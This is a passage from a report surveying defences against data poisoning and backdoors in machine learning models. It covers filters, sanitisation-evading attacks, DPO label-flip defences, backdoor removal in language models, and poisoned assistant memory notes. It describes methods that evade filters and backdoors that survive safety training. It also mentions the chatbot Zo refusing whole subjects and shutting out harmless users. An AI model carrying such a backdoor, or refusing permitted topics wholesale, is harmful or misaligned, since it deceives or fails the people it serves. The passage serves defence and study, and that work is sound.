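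SafetyMix cannot measure this drawback, because every message in it has one correct label. It does show that filters discard much good data even without real disagreement over labels. When trolls flipped most of their labels, only 54 per cent of the examples removed by the best filter came from trolls. An operator could send disputed labels to human reviewers instead of deleting them, but reviewers cost money and may share the majority's view. Microsoft's chatbot Zo refused to discuss whole subjects, which avoided the need to judge users but also shut out harmless ones.

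### Filters for online learning

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) asked when a filter can stop an attacker from moving a model to a chosen target. Their model is a simple classifier that updates after every example. The attacker knows the filter's rule and can insert examples anywhere in the stream.

Each update pushes the weights in a direction that depends on the example and its label. If the filter accepts examples that push towards the target, even weakly, the attacker can keep sending them. If every acceptable example pushes away from the target, no number of them will be enough. The paper applies this reasoning to four defences:

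- A size limit rejects examples whose values are too large overall. It always allows fast poisoning, because small examples can push in any direction.
- A trusted labeller lets the attacker choose the input but not its label. This can permit fast poisoning or make the target unreachable, depending on which inputs have labels that help the attacker.
- A distance limit rejects examples far from the average of their class. It allows fast poisoning if it is loose enough to accept an example whose values are all zero.
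- A slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, so it ignores differences that don't help to separate the classes. It is also weak if it is too loose.

"Fast" here means the number of poisoned examples grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. If 50 examples bring the weights within a tenth of the target, about 100 bring them within a hundredth.

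In experiments on tumour measurements, film reviews and two sets of images, the slab filter did best, as it could block the attack while keeping 70 to 80 per cent of clean examples. Another test made the attack harder by letting the attacker know only past data and supply a tenth of the stream at random positions. In that test, filters usually worked best when they kept 70 or 90 per cent of clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning, while looser ones let the poison through.

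The difficulty of the task also mattered. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a single number determines the right answer, and an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause mistakes on at most 10 per cent of the clean examples. In another, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example teaches the model about only one of them. The same proportion of poison then almost certainly causes mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples.

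The researchers used clean data that the attacker could not tamper with to set up the filters based on class averages. A real operator may not have such data.

### Poison that looks normal

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past defences that remove suspicious training data. They added about 124 poisoned emails to the 4,137 used to train a spam filter, an increase of 3 per cent. The defender then removed the 5 per cent of each class that looked most unusual, but the spam filter's error rate still rose from 3 to 24 per cent. In a test on film reviews, the same share of poison raised the error rate from 12 to 29 per cent.

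They separately tested five ways of finding unusual examples: distance from the class average, the slab filter, distance from the nearest neighbours, a poor fit to the trained model, and an unusual combination of features. The attack aimed to evade all five at once, since a real attacker might not know which one the defender uses.

One attack method placed the poisoned examples close together, so that a filter for isolated points would not catch them. The paper proves that, for the simple two-class models it studies and a fixed filter of a common kind, copies of two different examples can do anything a more varied set could. A check for near-identical emails, which was not among the five defences, might therefore have helped.

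The attacker also chooses a bad model first, picking weights that make many mistakes on new data, and then calculates which examples would train the model towards those weights. Because these examples fit the bad model well, a defender who discards poorly fitting data will tend to keep them. An earlier version of the attack without this step raised the error rate to only 10 per cent against the same defence.

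Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method, which few outsiders would have. The result is best read as a warning about how researchers test defences. The same filters stopped every older attack the team tried, so tests against those attacks alone would have made the filters look reliable.

The slab filter was the strongest defence in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it lowered the error by only a few percentage points in the spam experiment, where the attacker had a different goal. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the attacker has to reach one particular set of weights, and a filter can prevent that without preventing every other kind of damage. Koh and colleagues' attacker could succeed with any model that made enough mistakes.

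### Limiting the influence of each item

If a filter cannot recognise poison, the training method can still limit how far any one item moves the model, for instance by capping the size of each item's push on the weights. This stops one huge email or one extreme rating, but not many small pushes in the same direction. If 10,000 honest ratings push equally hard in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their combined push is only about 100 times that of one rating, because the total grows with the square root of the number. Two hundred poisoned ratings of the same size, all pushing the same way, have a combined push of 200 times that of one rating, twice that of the honest ratings.

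Another common method, regularisation, penalises large weights and so reduces the effect of each example. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make a model easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples. Presumably those examples then keep influencing its weights instead of losing their effect once the model has learned them.

Training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote gives a firmer limit, because each item can change at most one vote. If 600 of 1,000 models give the right answer and 400 give the wrong one, the attacker needs at least 100 poisoned items to force a tie. The defender has to train all 1,000 models.

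Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested a cheaper method for DPO. Their attacker reverses people's preferences in some of the pairs of answers. For a simple type of model, the effect of reversing a pair on its push is the same at every stage of training, so the defender can calculate its size in advance:

*s* = *β* ‖*ψ*(*x*, *y*₁) − *ψ*(*x*, *y*₂)‖

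Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, *ψ* turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and *β* is a training setting. Pairs with very different answers score highest. The defender removes the *K* highest-scoring pairs, or gives them less weight, without trying to work out which pairs the attacker reversed. *K* is the largest number of reversals the defender expects.

In the main test, an attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 pairs. The researchers measured how far the model's behaviour moved from that of a clean model, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target, removal cut it only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both cases used regularisation.

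Yang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 per cent is an extreme amount of poison. With fewer reversals, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it discards good data. It also needs a correct upper limit on the number of reversals. The paper proves a limit on the damage, but the version a defender can calculate from the scores alone is never lower than the worst damage an attacker could do to an undefended model in a single update. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method helps than the proof is, but their main models were much simpler than a chatbot.

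*P2P* (2025) counters a hidden backdoor by adding a harmless one. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a trigger to a small portion of the examples and gives them different labels. The developer then adds the same trigger to later inputs so that the model uses those labels instead of following any hidden backdoor. The paper reports a significant fall in attack success with little loss of performance. The method is best suited to tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

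### Waiting and testing before release

Delaying training is a defence against sudden bursts. If the operator of the fixed-step detector collected a day's traffic and shuffled it before training, a burst in a quiet hour would do no more harm than the same requests spread over the day. But the detector would then always be a day behind, which is too slow for a filter that has to catch phishing.

Waiting also gives the operator time to test the new version, although tests can easily miss a rare fault. If the poison affects one question in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions has less than a 10 per cent chance of including an affected question.

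Releasing the new version to a few users first limits the number of people harmed, but it too is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If the service handles a million conversations a day and gives 1 per cent of them to the new version, a fault that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear about once every ten days.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Because ordinary tests miss backdoors, some defenders search the weights for signs of one. In the usual method for classifiers, described in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the defender calculates a statistic for each possible answer and treats the model as poisoned if one answer stands out. The search is harder in a language model, which has no short list of answers to compare. The paper credits a method called CSO-LLM with excellent detection rates, few false alarms and accurate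 recovery of the trigger phrase, and adapts it to backdoors that make a model write long, expensive answers.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found that detectors designed for specific kinds of backdoor generalised poorly to others. It also found that neither adjusting a model's weights nor deleting some of them reliably removed EmbedX, a backdoor in the part of the model that turns words into numbers.

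Removal is easier when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction that represents the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

They found that this direction overlaps with the ones that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it carelessly makes the model more willing to help with harm. Their method first finds four refusal directions and takes *u*, the part of *b* that lies outside them. It then changes each block of weights *W* to

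*W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖²

This removes the backdoor direction and leaves the refusal directions unchanged. The more they overlap, the shorter *u* is and the larger the edit must be. When *b* has length 1 and *u* has length 0.44, the edit is 2.3 times as large as one that ignores refusals.

Kim and colleagues report that their method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they tested, with a rate of 0 per cent for backdoors that insert malicious code. The method requires no further training and no access to the poisoned data. But it must be given the backdoor's trigger, which a company that does not suspect a backdoor will not have.

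Ordinary later training removes some backdoors even when no one is looking for them, as it did in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But when Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into a Claude model, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. A company therefore cannot assume that its usual training will remove a backdoor.

### Rolling back an update

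When an operator does find poison, how hard it is to remove depends on how the system learned. If the system is a spam filter that works by counting words, the operator can undo the damage exactly. Subtracting the ten attack emails from the counts returns the score for "Henderson" from 0.81 to 0.17. The operator only has to know which emails to subtract, and source records help identify them.

A language model has no equivalent, because each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. The operator has to restore a copy from before the poison and either give up everything the model has learned since or retrain it on cleaned data. If the model updates every few hours, the operator may lose a few days of learning. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the operator could have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the process.

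Automatic rules can limit the damage before anyone has identified the cause. Kloft and Laskov, for example, suggest that a detector should stop learning when false alarms become too common. However, an attacker could trigger this rule deliberately to keep the detector from adapting to real changes in traffic.

### Reviewing and deleting stored memories

An assistant could delete saved notes after a fixed time, but the time would have to be short. If each retrieval has an independent 25 per cent chance of changing the outcome, as assumed earlier, a poisoned note retrieved three times a week has a 98 per cent chance of changing at least one outcome within a month. Expiry therefore does more to limit how long a false note lasts than to prevent the first bad answer. It also deletes useful notes, such as a record of a user's allergy.

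The assistant can intervene earlier by asking the user to approve each note before saving it. A person who clicked a "Summarize with AI" button would then see a request to remember a company as a trusted source, and might wonder why. But people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them.

Labelling each note with its source would help when the text came from an email or a web page. It would help less with those buttons, because they fill in the user's own first message, and a simple label would show the note as the user's request.

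### Advice and tested results

Much of the official material on poisoning consists of lists of threats and recommended measures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with Microsoft, CrowdStrike and other companies helped add more than 45 attack techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies to the ATLAS catalogue. These numbers do not measure how well any mitigation works. The catalogue also includes cases that are not well established, such as its entry on Tay.

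Bursztein's recommendation to limit each user's share of the training data is also advice rather than an experimental result, though he has dealt with real attacks on Gmail. The table separates experimental measurements from claims that rest mainly on argument or calculation.

| Defence | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each account | Calculation | Attackers can open more accounts |
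| Rejecting harmful emails, Nelson and colleagues | Caught every general attack email | Missed targeted attacks |
| Judging users and labels together, Ju and colleagues | Error cut from 31% to 12% | Made matters worse against subtle abuse marked as safe |
| Slab filter, Wang and colleagues | Best of the filters tested on four datasets | Lowered the error by only a few points against Koh and colleagues' attack |
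| Removing high-impact pairs, Yang and colleagues | Distance from the clean model cut from 0.155 to 0.018 | Small benefit against a targeted attack |
| Editing out a backdoor, Kim and colleagues | 0% attack success for malicious code | Needs the trigger |
| Shuffling a day's data before training | Calculation | Slower response to real changes |
| Expiry of stored notes | Calculation | A note may take effect before it expires |

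MITRE's project has also begun writing code that lets organisations simulate attacks on their own systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots.
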